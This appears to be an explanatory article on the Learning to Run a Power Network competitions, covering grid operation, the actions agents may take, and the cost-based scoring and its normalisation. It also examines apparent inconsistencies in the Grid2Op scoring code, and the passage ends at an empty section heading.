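# Scoring and Scenario Design in the Learning to Run a Power Network Competitions

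## What the competitions ask of an agent

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which programs operate a simulated transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the regions that consume it. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, began the series in 2019 with research partners, and the latest edition took place in 2026. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, that chooses an action every five minutes of simulated time. The organisers run each agent on scenarios that its makers have never seen. A scenario is one test run, at most a week long, with fixed series of demand, generation and planned maintenance.

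RTE started the competitions for practical reasons. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that wind and solar power make the operator's work less predictable, while flat consumption and public resistance make new lines hard to build. Operators therefore have to run the existing grid closer to its limits. The organisers hoped that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, would find ways to do this that human operators miss. Entrants may use other methods, and many combine learning with hand-written rules, search or optimisation.

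### How a grid fails

Nobody can send power from one chosen power station to one chosen town. Generators feed power in at some points, consumers draw it out at others, and in between it spreads over every available path, with more of it on the paths of lower resistance. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, the organisers' white paper for newcomers, start from the heat P that a current I produces in a line of resistance R:

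P = I²R

The heat a power line gives off grows with the square of its current, so 10% more current produces 21% more heat. Hot metal expands, so the line sags towards the ground, and the current may jump across the gap. Kelly and colleagues attribute the North American blackout of 2003 to this. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, the largest current it may carry. A line's loading is its current divided by this limit, and a line with a loading above 1 is overloaded.

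A brief overload does little harm. If it lasts, automatic protection disconnects, or "trips", the line. The power that the line was carrying then moves to the lines that remain. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use a standard approximation for the new flow on a line ℓ after the loss of a line e:

new flow on ℓ = f_ℓ + L_{ℓ,e} · f_e

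Here f_ℓ and f_e are the flows before the loss, and L_{ℓ,e} is the fraction of e's flow that moves to ℓ, which follows from the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 80 MW each. If one trips, each of the others takes on half of its flow (L = 0.5) and rises to 120 MW. Both are now overloaded and will trip if nobody acts. This is a cascade, and here it cuts off everyone at the far end.

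Real operators try to prevent such a chain. Kelly and colleagues describe their standard rule, which is that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. In the example, operators would hold the transfer to 200 MW, although the three lines together could carry 300 MW. Operators also have to keep voltage within a fixed range and match generation to consumption at every moment. For the 2020 competitions, the organisers left both tasks to the simulator, so the agent's main task was to keep the lines below their limits.

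### One five-minute step

At the start of each step, the agent receives the full state of the grid: the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every point, and how long each disconnected line has been out. It may also receive a forecast. The 2019 forecast covered production and demand one step ahead, with some random error. The 2026 forecast covered demand and renewable output for the next hour, and the agent also saw the time left before each line's next planned outage.

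It can then do nothing, which is often the right choice, or act in one or more of these ways:

- A topology action switches a line in or out, or regroups the equipment at a substation. A substation in these simulations has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and consumers connect. If the agent moves some of the connections to the second bar, it splits the substation into two electrical nodes, and power has to take different routes through the grid.
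- Redispatching orders generators to produce more or less than the market schedule.
- Curtailment orders wind or solar plants to produce less than they could.
- Storage actions charge or discharge batteries.

The number of possible topologies is enormous even on a small grid. Marot and colleagues count them for the 2019 grid, which has 20 lines and 16 generators and loads. Each line can be in or out, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, and each of the 56 connections (two ends per line, plus the 16) can sit on either busbar, which multiplies that by 2⁵⁶. By 2020 an agent could choose among more than 70,000 discrete actions in a single step. Redispatching instead changes how much generators produce, within tight physical limits. In five minutes a generator can lower its output only by the smaller of its distance from minimum output and its ramp limit, the fastest change its machinery allows.

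The rules also restrict how often an agent may act. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) gives typical limits for the 2021 edition: one substation per step, and one action on the same piece of equipment in 15 minutes. An overloaded line trips after about 15 minutes, and the agent may then have to wait up to a day to reconnect it. The agent therefore has time for roughly three substation changes before the line trips, each at a different substation. An early mistake uses up moves that the agent may need a few minutes later. The 2026 rules allowed more actions, with one substation change and one line operation per step in each of three regions, but a line loaded beyond twice its limit tripped at once.

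Before acting, an agent may test an action in a built-in simulation, much as a human operator would run a study. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that all ten leading teams in each track of the second 2020 competition used this function. The simulation leaves out unexpected events, so an action that looks safe can still fail if a line disconnects a moment later. Simulating also takes computing time. In 2019 an agent received a score only if it finished a scenario within 20 minutes of computing, and the entries that relied most on simulation had to cut their search short.

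After the agent chooses an action, the simulator checks it against the rules, computes the new flows, updates the count of how long each line has been overloaded, and advances five minutes. A week takes 2,016 such steps.

According to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the agent that the company entered in 2023 intervenes only when it detects or predicts congestion. It looks for a topology action, and adds redispatching or curtailment if that is not enough. In quiet periods, it undoes its earlier changes to return the grid towards its original layout.

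### Why rerouting is cheap and redispatching is not

Artelys' order of preference follows cost. Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies from least to most costly: switching lines, splitting or joining busbars, redispatching generators, and disconnecting consumers. A topology action uses equipment already in the substation, which the operator works by remote control. No power station changes its output, so the operator owes no compensation. The remaining cost is indirect, because a new layout changes the flows and therefore the energy lost as heat in the lines. Frequent switching also wears out equipment, and the organisers address this with the waiting times.

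Redispatching changes production levels that the market has already set. In the example of the three lines, to reduce the flow on the two remaining lines from 120 to 100 MW each, an operator would have to turn down generators at the sending end by 40 MW and turn up others at the receiving end by the same amount. The generators turned up had not been selected in the market, usually because they cost more to run. The operator pays the difference in cost and compensates the affected producers. Curtailment also wastes power that is nearly free and emits no carbon.

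Operators nevertheless make little use of the cheap remedy. According to Kelly and colleagues, there are too many options to simulate with existing tools in the time available, so operators rely on experience. The organisers built the competitions largely around this problem.

### How a scenario ends

A scenario runs to its last step unless a blackout ends it early. Any loss of supply to consumers, even at a single substation, counts as a blackout, whether a cascade or one bad switching action caused it. Unlike a real operator, an agent cannot deliberately cut off some consumers to save the rest of the grid.

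A scenario also ends when the simulation has no valid solution, either because the flow equations have none or because the agent's orders leave the generators unable to balance demand within their limits. Krame Kadurha and colleagues counted such endings in their own runs of 764 scenarios in the 2026 environment. An agent that never acted completed 152 scenarios, and their own controller completed 706. An optimiser that adjusted only generators, curtailment and batteries completed 70, and 485 of its failures came from impossible generator orders, so costly actions can themselves cause a blackout.

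### The editions

The 2019 edition used a standard engineering test grid, IEEE 14, named for its 14 substations. Later editions used all or part of a larger one, IEEE 118. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes of the grids up to 2022, and L2RPN's *Competitions*, the organisers' list of editions, shows when maintenance and redispatching were added. The two competitions of 2020 were named after their host conferences, WCCI (computational intelligence) and NeurIPS (machine learning). The NeurIPS competition had two tracks. One kept the WCCI grid and added an opponent, the part of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning, and the other used a larger grid. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), a paper that uses the competitions as test beds, describes the whole NeurIPS competition as if it were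 the first track.

| Edition | Grid | Scenario length | Distinctive difficulty | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines, 5 generators | Several days | Topology actions only; no maintenance or sudden outages | Spare capacity on the lines; zero after a blackout |
| WCCI 2020 | 59 lines, 22 generators | | Larger grid, maintenance, redispatching | Result relative to an agent that does nothing |
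| NeurIPS 2020 | Robustness track: 59 lines; adaptability track: IEEE 118 | One week | Robustness: an opponent; adaptability: unfamiliar shares of renewable power | Operating cost |
| 2021 | One third of IEEE 118 | One week | Opponent, curtailment, alarms to a human operator | Operating cost, alarms |
| 2022 | 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators | One week | Batteries; under 3% fossil generation | Operating cost |
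| 2023 | 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators | One week | Separate actions in three zones; alerts before likely failures | Operating cost, use of renewables, alerts |
| AI4RealNet 2026 | 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators | One week | An opponent in each of three regions; a retraining step | Operating cost, use of renewables |

The last edition is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) lists RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT among the project's partners. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced plans for three competitions in 2026, covering the power grid, railways and air traffic.

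The 2019 competition scored agents on the spare capacity of the lines. From the second competition of 2020 onwards, the score has depended wholly or partly on operating cost, and the organisers have followed the same steps in order. They first calculate the cost of an agent's performance in each scenario, including losses, corrective actions and any blackout. They then normalise that cost to a score on a fixed scale, because a mild week and a week of peak demand cost different amounts to run. Next, they select scenarios that are hard enough to separate good agents from poor ones but still possible to complete. They hide these scenarios from the entrants, using one set for feedback during the competition and another for the final test. Finally, they rank the entries, which in the second competition of 2020 meant averaging each agent's scores over 24 test weeks, two for every month of the year.

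## Putting a price on one scenario

In 2019 the organisers gave agents points for spare capacity on the lines. Since 2020 they have scored agents in money, because the allowed actions changed. In 2019 an agent could only change the topology, which costs the operator almost nothing. Once agents could also raise or lower generator output, they could relieve some overloads by spending money, and a score that ignored the expense would have favoured the agents that spent most.

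### Spare capacity in 2019

Marot and colleagues defined the margin of a line ℓ at step t as

margin_ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 − i_ℓ(t) / imax_ℓ)

where i is the current on the line and imax is its thermal limit. A line at 70% of its limit has a margin of 0.3, and a line at or above its limit has a margin of 0. The organisers then put each margin x through a curve,

f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²

and added the results over all lines to get the score of the step, and over all steps to get the score of the scenario. A step earned nothing if the agent chose an illegal action or if the flow equations had no solution. A blackout at any point reduced the score of the whole scenario to zero.

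For a line below its limit, 1 − x is the line's loading ρ, so the line scores 1 − ρ². Lowering a line's loading from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.17 points, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.05. Marot and colleagues wanted this difference because a heavily loaded line soon limits any further transfer of power, whereas extra room on a nearly empty line hardly adds to what the grid can carry. The total score is also higher when flows are spread evenly. Two lines with loadings of 1.0 and 0.2 score 0.96 points in total, compared with 1.28 if both are at 0.6.

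The heat lost in a line also grows with the square of its current, so an agent that raised this score would usually reduce losses too, which the organisers counted as one of the score's benefits. The score tracks losses only roughly, because it weights every line equally and real losses depend on each line's resistance.

The 2019 score had a serious defect as a reward for training. A learning program improves by finding which actions raise its reward, but an overloaded line earns zero whether it is at 105% of its limit or 150%. An action that takes the line from 150% to 105% therefore gains nothing on that line, although it may be the right first step of two. Because the gradient is zero under overload, Marot and colleagues called their own score a poor reward to learn from. LearningRL, one of the three teams whose agents finished all ten test scenarios, trained on its own reward, which penalised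 overloads heavily.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also penalise overloads directly in the controller they entered in 2026. When it compares actions, it penalises each overloaded line by 200 times the square of its excess over the limit, and by up to four times that amount as the line approaches its automatic trip. Before that increase, the penalty for a line at 150% of its limit is 100 times the penalty for a line at 105%.

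The zero for a blackout was also coarse, because an agent that failed in the first hour received the same score as one that failed in the last. Points accumulated at each step and scenarios lasted from one to three days, so a blackout in a three-day scenario lost an agent roughly three times as many points as one in a one-day scenario. The rule did put security first. Marot and colleagues report that entrants concentrated on finishing scenarios, since a single blackout made winning impossible, and did little to improve the flows beyond that.

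### The bill for one step

For the 2020 competitions, the organisers replaced the points with an estimate of what the operator would pay. They explained the formula to entrants on the website of that year's second competition, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020). The calculation is in the code of Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which the competitions have used since 2020. The explanation and the code differ in places, and the terms below follow the code.

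RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* contains the calculation for a single step. It begins with the marginal price, which is the cost per megawatt-hour of the most expensive generator running at that moment, and multiplies all the energy in the bill by that price:

cost of a step = (losses + redispatch + curtailment + storage) × marginal price × 1/12

The four quantities are in megawatts, and the factor 1/12 turns five minutes into a fraction of an hour.

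- Losses are generation minus consumption. The operator has to buy this energy on the market.
- Redispatch is the difference between each generator's market schedule and the output it has been ordered to produce, added up over all generators without regard to sign.
- Curtailment is the wind and solar power that the agent has told plants not to produce.
- Storage is the power flowing into or out of the batteries.

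Topology actions have no direct cost, so they change the total only through their effect on losses. Illegal actions also add no direct cost, unlike in 2019. The simulator ignores them, and the step proceeds as if the agent had done nothing.

The redispatch term counts increases and decreases in generation equally because the organisers assumed that the operator pays both the producer who raises output and the one who lowers it. The competition's website gives the term as twice the redispatched energy times the marginal price. To justify pricing redispatch, the organisers cited Germany, where they said it had recently added an avoidable €1 billion a year to operating costs.

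The charge applies at every step until the agent reverses the redispatch. Suppose an agent turns one generator down by 40 MW and another up by 40 MW, as in the earlier example of the three lines, while the marginal price is €50 per megawatt-hour. The charge is 80 MW × €50/MWh, or €4,000 an hour. If the agent never reverses the change, it costs €96,000 a day at that price. An agent therefore has good reason to reverse redispatch that is no longer needed. When every line is at or below 90% of its limit, the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues tries to lift curtailment and move generators back towards their market schedule, provided that its forecast shows every line staying below that level.

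The single price simplifies the real bill in two ways. First, the code charges the same for every redispatched megawatt-hour, regardless of the generators' running costs. An agent pays as much to shift output between two identical plants as to replace a cheap plant with an expensive one. A real operator would pay far less for the first, because the plant that reduces its output saves fuel. Second, an agent can change the price. If the most expensive generator running costs €50 per megawatt-hour and the agent's orders start up one that costs €80, the new price applies to everything in the bill. With losses of 20 MW, that adds €600 an hour to the cost of losses alone.

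The cost of a scenario consisted of losses and redispatch in 2020, and also included curtailment and batteries in 2022. For the 2022 edition, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2rpn_wcci2022_scorefun* replaces the marginal price with a flat €10 per megawatt-hour, for storage only. Storing a megawatt-hour and releasing it later therefore costs an agent €20, compared with €100 at a marginal price of €50. In the 2023 scoring code, RTE (2023) returned to the original function, which charges storage at the marginal price by default.

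The score was based entirely on operating cost in 2022 but has since included other aims. Operating cost has a default weight of 60% in the 2023 code, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues give its weight in 2026 as 80%.

RTE's code for calculating a scenario's cost includes a warning against using that cost as a training reward, because lower values are better and the cost isn't scaled for learning. Entrants have been free to design their own rewards in every edition since.

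### The bill for a blackout

If an agent fails before the end, the organisers charge it for all the electricity that consumers would have used in the rest of the scenario. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* is the published version of the 2020 scoring, and the 2023 code reuses it for the operating cost. After adding up the bills for the steps the agent completed, it adds

blackout cost = demand in all remaining steps × highest generator cost

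The highest generator cost is the cost of the most expensive generator on the grid, whether or not it is running. The organisers fix each scenario's demand in advance, so the code can take the demand after the failure from a reference agent's stored run.

Published accounts of the rule differ on the price. On the competition's website, the organisers multiply the marginal price by a factor β, which they describe only as greater than 1. Serré and colleagues, who designed the 2022 edition, describe the charge as the electricity left to supply times the current price, with no extra factor. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) applies the competition's metric to a five-substation grid and keeps β, also without giving its value.

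The code's rule amounts to a β that changes from step to step. If the most expensive generator on the grid costs €100 and the most expensive one running costs €50, β is 2. If the most expensive generator is already running, β is 1, and an unserved megawatt-hour costs no more than a megawatt-hour lost as heat.

### A worked week

For a sense of scale, suppose demand stays at 1,000 MW and losses at 20 MW for all 168 hours of a week, the marginal price is €50 per megawatt-hour, and unserved energy costs €100 per megawatt-hour.

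Losses cost 20 × €50 = €1,000 an hour, so finishing the week with topology actions alone costs €168,000. Every hour without supply costs 1,000 × €100 = €100,000. If the grid collapses halfway through the week, losses cost €84,000 for the first 84 hours and the blackout costs €8.4 million for the remaining 84, about €8.48 million in total. If the grid collapses at the start, the cost is €16.8 million.

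The gap explains why Serré and colleagues argue that, in the 2022 score, blackouts cost so much more than anything else that an agent that completes a scenario always scores better than one that does not, even if the second agent's actions were cheaper. In the worked week, their claim is nearly always true.

Let one agent finish the week after spending €100,000 on redispatching. Its cost is €268,000. Let another agent spend nothing on corrections and lose the grid h hours before the end. It saves €1,000 of losses for each of those hours and pays €100,000 for unserved energy, so its cost is

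€168,000 + h × €99,000

The two costs are equal when h is 1.01, or about one hour before the end. If the second agent's grid collapses half an hour before the end, its cost is €217,500, and it scores better than the agent that avoided a blackout. €100,000 is a plausible amount to spend, since the 40 MW shift described above costs €4,000 an hour and would reach that total in 25 hours.

The exceptions do not make it profitable to let the grid collapse on purpose. In any given hour, redispatching costs more than a blackout only if it moves almost the whole demand of 1,000 MW from one set of generators to another. The exceptions arise from precaution, as when an agent holds a 40 MW shift for the whole week in case a line fails. That agent pays €672,000 more than one that takes the risk. If the failure would cause a blackout halfway through the week, the precaution lowers the expected cost only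 when the risk of that blackout is above about 8%. The price of unserved energy therefore determines how much precaution is worth paying for. Real operators routinely accept such costs because their rules require the grid to survive the loss of any single element.

### A missing conversion

The code appears to charge much more for a blackout than this arithmetic gives. In the function for a single step, RTE converts megawatts into megawatt-hours before multiplying by the price, and included a comment reminding programmers to do so. The blackout charge skips this conversion. The code adds up the remaining demand, one value in megawatts for every five-minute step, and multiplies the sum by the highest generator cost. An hour without supply contains twelve steps, so it costs twelve times as much as it should.

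There is no explanation in the code. It could be an oversight. In the formula on the competition's website, losses and redispatching are expressed as energy but the blackout is just "Load(t)", and a programmer who followed it literally might well have left out the conversion. It could also be deliberate, since a factor of twelve satisfies the condition that β is greater than 1.

The organisers wrote that the cost of a do-nothing agent could reach billions of dollars. At a price of 100 per megawatt-hour, a grid that collapsed at the start of a single week would need a demand of about 60,000 MW to cost a billion with the conversion, or about 5,000 MW without it. The smaller figure is much more plausible for a test grid of this size. But if the organisers meant the total over 24 test weeks, a demand of about 2,500 MW would be enough even with the conversion, so the remark is only weak evidence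 that the conversion was left out.

In the example week, the missing conversion puts the cost of one five-minute step without supply at €100,000. The agent that spent €100,000 on redispatching then ties with one that fails a single step before the end, which makes the claim by Serré and colleagues very nearly true. The table compares this reading of the code with the same price after conversion and with the current price that Serré and colleagues describe.

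| Price of unserved energy | One hour without supply | Week with a blackout at half time | Time before the end at which a blackout costs the same as €100,000 of redispatching | Risk of a half-time blackout above which a €672,000 precaution pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current price, €50 per MWh (Serré and colleagues) | €50,000 | €4.28 million | about 2 hours | 16% |
| Highest generator cost, €100 per MWh | €100,000 | €8.48 million | about 1 hour | 8% |
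| The same, without conversion to hours | €1.2 million | €100.9 million | one step | 0.7% |

The differences in the last column matter most for an agent's design. Without the conversion, a week of precautionary redispatching is worth its cost even when the blackout risk it removes is less than one in a hundred. With the price that Serré and colleagues describe, the same spending is worthwhile only when that risk is above about one in six. The normalised score reduces these differences somewhat, because the organisers apply the same blackout price to the reference agents.

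### What a lost megawatt-hour is worth

All of these prices come from the cost of generating electricity. Economists who study power cuts instead estimate how much people lose when electricity they wanted does not arrive, which they call the value of lost load. It covers stopped production, spoiled food, stranded passengers and similar losses, and it varies with the country, the type of customer, the time of day and the length of the outage. Estimates commonly range from several thousand to tens of thousands of euros per megawatt-hour.

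The €100 in the worked week is below the usual range for the value of lost load by a factor of at least several tens. The missing conversion raises the effective price to €1,200 per megawatt-hour, which is still below that range. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues note that the simulator does not account for the value of lost load, because any unmet demand ends the scenario.

The organisers told entrants that a real blackout would cost more than the competition's price once its wider effects on the economy were included, and directed them to an online calculator of blackout costs. They also acknowledged a simplification that raises the price. The competition charges for every step until the scenario ends, whereas operators usually restore a real grid within hours or days.

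The two simplifications do not cancel out. If the value of lost load is €10,000 per megawatt-hour and operators restore the whole grid after three hours, a blackout in the worked week would cost consumers €30 million, whether it happened on Monday or on Sunday. With the price properly converted, the competition's charge falls from €16.8 million for a blackout at the very start to €100,000 for one an hour before the end. Without the conversion, the charge starts at about €200 million and drops below €30 million when fewer than 25 hours remain.

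The same collapse, leaving the same number of people without power, can cost an agent very different amounts depending on when it happens. The organisers chose this rule to encourage agents to run the grid for as long as possible. It lets them distinguish an agent that fails on Tuesday from one that fails on Saturday, which the 2019 score could not do, and they do not have to simulate how operators would restore the grid. But the rule penalises failures late in the week only lightly, even though they can come from the same poor judgement as early ones.

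The amount at stake also depends on the scenario's length and demand. The organisers mention test scenarios of between one day and one week on the competition's website. With a demand of 1,000 MW and the converted price, a blackout at the start costs €2.4 million in a one-day scenario and €16.8 million in a week-long one. A blackout also costs more in a cold week with high demand than in a mild one. If the organisers simply added up these costs, a few long or high-demand scenarios would decide the ranking.

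## Turning the cost into a score between -100 and 100

The organisers rescaled each scenario's cost before averaging so that a few high-cost scenarios would not decide the ranking. Their CodaLab page gives a simpler reason, that raw costs are hard to read. For example, it is hard to tell at a glance that an agent with a cost of 33,025,056 did worse than one with 33,025,053. The page also has a formula that adds up the costs of all scenarios, but the organisers did not rank entries by that sum.

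The range of costs differs between scenarios, so each scenario needs its own fixed points for the scale. The organisers get these by running two reference agents on the scenario.

### The reference runs

The do-nothing agent never acts, but it plays under the same rules as the submitted agents, so overloaded lines trip, maintenance takes lines out of service, and the opponent attacks in the editions that have one. The organisers expected its grid to collapse in most scenarios.

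The reconnection-only agent does nothing except put disconnected lines back in service. The organisers run it with overload trips switched off, so a line can stay at 150% of its limit all week without being disconnected. This prevents cascades, and the run normally reaches the last step with energy losses as its only cost. The agent has to reconnect lines because they do not return to service by themselves after maintenance, and a grid that is missing a line for days usually loses more energy as heat.

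No operator could run a real grid this way, and the organisers called their reference controllers theoretical. Marot and colleagues report that under the ordinary rules the reconnection-only agent scores only 25.75 on the WCCI 2020 competition and 10.76 on the robustness track. With the trips off, the same behaviour defines a score of 80. Most of the gap comes from the difficulty of keeping lines below their limits. Marot and colleagues also released an expert system as a baseline. It scored about 25 on the robustness track, which they considered a very decent start.

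The comparison is fair only if the agent and the reference agents face the same events. Maintenance and attacks depend on random numbers, so RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.underlying_statistics*, which runs the reference agents and stores their results, strongly recommends fixing the seeds, the starting values used to generate those numbers. The scoring code reuses stored reference runs without checking that the seeds still match, and a note in the code lists this check as work to be done. Anyone who changes the seeds at home without clearing the stored runs will compare their agent with reference agents that faced different attacks.

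RTE's code also relies on the reconnection-only run reaching the end of the scenario. It takes the scenario's length and demand from that run and adds no blackout charge to the run's cost. If the run stopped early, for instance because an outage cut off a substation, the code would treat the scenario as shorter than it is.

### Four anchors and three straight lines

The organisers tie four costs to four scores:

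- -100 goes to W, the cost of a blackout before the first step. This is the scenario's whole demand at the highest generator cost.
- 0 goes to N, the cost of the do-nothing agent.
- 80 goes to R, the cost of the reconnection-only agent.
- 100 goes to B, a cost 20% below R. Since R consists of losses, an agent reaches B if it finishes without any paid correction and loses a fifth less energy as heat.

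Between neighbouring anchors the score follows a straight line. For an agent with cost C:

score = 80 + 20 × (R − C) / (R − B), if C lies between B and R

score = 80 × (N − C) / (N − R), if C lies between R and N

score = −100 × (C − N) / (W − N), if C lies between N and W

A saving of more than 20% earns nothing extra, because the score is capped at 100. The organisers warned entrants that 100 was probably out of reach in most scenarios and that any positive score was good. L2RPN's results page for WCCI 2020 listed only the entrants who had beaten the do-nothing agent.

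The final score is the average over the scenarios. With 24 scenarios, an immediate blackout in a week that the agent would otherwise have finished at 80 changes that week's score to -100 and lowers the average by 180/24, or 7.5 points. The organisers also gave -100 to entries that ran for more than 30 minutes, and told entrants that a displayed score of -100 probably meant an invalid submission.

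### Scores for the worked week

The example week in the previous section had a demand of 1,000 MW, losses of 20 MW, a marginal price of €50 per megawatt-hour and a price of €100 per megawatt-hour for unserved energy. An immediate blackout costs €16.8 million (W). Suppose the do-nothing agent blacks out halfway through the week, which costs €8.484 million (N). The reconnection-only agent pays €168,000 for losses (R), and 80% of that is €134,400 (B).

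Suppose an entrant's agent keeps the grid running for 75% of the week. It pays €126,000 for losses and €4.2 million for the blackout, €4.326 million in all, so its score is

80 × (8.484 − 4.326) / (8.484 − 0.168) = 40

An agent that fails 40% of the way through the week has a cost of €10.147 million. That is more than the do-nothing agent's cost, and the agent scores -20. An agent that finishes the week after spending €100,000 on redispatching has a cost of €268,000 and scores 79.

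For the two agents that failed, the score depended only on when the blackout happened. With constant demand, each additional hour of operation lowers the cost by €99,000, which raises the score by 1.2 points up to the halfway point and by 0.95 points after it. In a real scenario, an hour at the evening peak counts for more than an hour at night, but scores up to 80 still depend almost entirely on how long the grid stayed up.

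An agent's spending has little effect on its score. Between 0 and 80, one point corresponds to about €104,000, which pays for 26 hours of the 40 MW shift from the earlier examples. An agent that holds the shift all week as a precaution spends €672,000 and scores 73.5 instead of 80. The public code appears to omit the conversion to hours in the blackout charge. If so, the blackout scores of 40 and -20 stay the same, but the agent that spent €100,000 scores 79.9 and the one that holds the shift all week scores 79.5.

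Above 80, one point corresponds to €1,680, or 25 minutes of the same shift, so a euro counts about 62 times as much as it does below 80. An agent that finishes the week with 10% lower losses and no redispatching scores 90. If it also shifts 40 MW for four hours, it pays another €16,000 and drops to 80.5. Beyond that, further spending and waste barely lower its score. An agent that has already spent €100,000 on redispatching gains only 0.16 points by cutting its losses by a tenth. Only agents that get through a week with almost no redispatching have much reason to reduce losses, which may be part of why nobody in the second 2020 competition earned any of the last 20 points.

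The rescaling does not change the 8% threshold of blackout risk above which the week-long precaution is worth its cost.

The scores change a good deal depending on when the do-nothing agent's grid collapses. The table gives the scores for the same five performances in the worked week at different collapse times. The last row follows the published rule for a week that the do-nothing agent completes.

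| Do-nothing agent's grid collapses | Blackout at 40% of the week | Blackout at 75% | Finishes, no paid corrections, ordinary losses | Finishes after €100,000 of redispatching | Finishes with 10% lower losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 10% of the week | 27 | 58 | 80 | 79.5 | 90 |
| at 50% | -20 | 40 | 80 | 79.0 | 90 |
| at 90% | -56 | -17 | 80 | 75.2 | 90 |
| never | -60 | -25 | 0 | -0.6 | 50 |

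A blackout at 75% of the week can score anywhere from -25 to 58. Some of this variation is deliberate, since an agent deserves less credit for surviving a quiet week. But the do-nothing agent's survival time indicates only when the first problem it could not survive occurred, not how hard that problem was to solve or how many more would follow. A week with one easily solved overload on Monday can have the same anchors as a week with a dozen difficult ones from Monday onwards.

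Spending usually has little effect on the score, but the table shows that it matters when the do-nothing agent fails late. The later that agent fails, the closer N is to R, and the fewer euros each of the 80 points between them represents. If it fails one hour before the end, the 80 points together represent €99,000, so the agent that finished after spending €100,000 on redispatching scores about 0.

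### When doing nothing is enough

The organisers give the do-nothing agent a score of 0 in every scenario, even when it reaches the end. When it does, they leave out the 80 anchor, and the scale runs in two straight lines, from -100 to 0 and from 0 to 100. An agent that finishes such a week with the same losses as the do-nothing agent also scores 0.

In *0 Score Issue*, a May 2020 post on the forum of the organisers' small practice competition, the team that had won the 2019 edition asked why an agent that had completed a scenario without a blackout had received -0.0 (djmax008, 2020). Benjamin Donnot of RTE replied that this was not a bug, because the do-nothing agent had also finished the scenario and the team's agent had not reduced the losses. The minus sign presumably means that the team's agent had a very slightly higher cost than the do-nothing agent. The organisers' CodaLab page later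 warned that slightly negative scores could occur in this way.

Without the rule, an agent could collect 80 points for a week that needed no operator. The rule also makes reducing losses worth more in quiet weeks, when a 1% saving earns five points, compared with one point in a week that the do-nothing agent fails to finish. The organisers told entrants that some scenarios would especially reward efficient management of losses.

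The rule also makes the average score harder to interpret. If six of 24 test weeks were quiet, an agent that finished all 24 without saving any losses would average 60, not 80. An agent that suffered a few blackouts in the other 18 weeks might have almost the same average as one that had none but had slightly higher costs in the quiet weeks. Entrants could tell these cases apart by looking at the scores for individual scenarios, which they could also see.

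RTE's public code handles the special case differently. It compares N with R and drops the 80 anchor only if the two costs are exactly equal, without checking whether the do-nothing agent finished. In a comment beside the test, the programmer assumes that any difference means the do-nothing agent failed.

The assumption holds when no line ever goes out of service, because the reconnection-only agent then has nothing to reconnect and both reference runs have the same cost. But if maintenance takes a line out and the do-nothing agent, which leaves it out, still completes the scenario, its losses will differ slightly from those of the other run. The code then keeps both anchors, so this small difference accounts for 80 points of the score.

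If the missing line raises the do-nothing agent's losses in the worked week by 1%, N is €169,680 and R is €168,000, a gap of only €1,680. An agent that reconnects the line and does nothing else scores 80. If it also shifts 40 MW for half an hour, it pays €2,000 more and its score falls to just below 0. Under the published rule, the two agents would score about 5 and about 0. The code can therefore turn a 1% difference in losses into 80 points, and spending affects the score more in such a week than in any other.

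This case may not be rare. On the robustness track the opponent disconnected lines every day, so the two reference runs would practically never have the same cost, and the code would treat any week that the do-nothing agent survived as one that it had failed. If the do-nothing run also had the lower cost, the anchors would be out of order, and the interpolation function that the code uses gives meaningless results when its anchors do not rise. A simple fix is to compare the number of steps that each reference agent completed, which the code already has and which would show directly whether the do-nothing agent finished.

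### Steep scores around zero

After the second 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues wrote that the normalisation around 0 had sometimes been too harsh, with agents losing up to 20 points over only a few steps. The score rises from -100 to 0 over the time that the do-nothing agent survives, so each step is worth more when that time is short. If the do-nothing agent survives half a week, one five-minute step is worth a tenth of a point. If a scenario starts with lines already overloaded and the do-nothing agent lasts only 15 steps, each step is worth 6.7 points, and an agent that fails 15 minutes earlier than the do-nothing agent scores -20.

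The same thing can happen near the end of a scenario. If the do-nothing agent fails 12 steps before the end, another agent earns 6.7 points for each further step it survives, so lasting only 15 minutes longer earns it 20 points.

These differences are weak evidence of the agents' quality. An agent that tries a switching action near the start of an overloaded scenario, and loses the grid a few minutes sooner as a result, scores well below one that does nothing. Losing 20 points in one of 24 scenarios lowers the average by 0.8 points. Only 2.3 points separated second and third place on the robustness track, so three such losses could have reversed them.

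Marot and colleagues wanted to soften the function so that it would better represent an agent that does not do very badly, but they did not propose a formula. They also wanted a new criterion to filter out scenarios that start with overloads, which would remove many of the steepest cases without changing the function.

The later scoring code has no such softening. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores*, written for the 2021 edition, calls the 2020 function for the operating cost and weights the result at 70%. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_wcci_2022_scores* builds on the 2020 class, as does the RTE code for 2023. The 2021 and 2023 scores also include other aims, so losing 20 points on operating cost lowers the total by 14 points in 2021 and 12 in 2023.

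### The published rule and the public code

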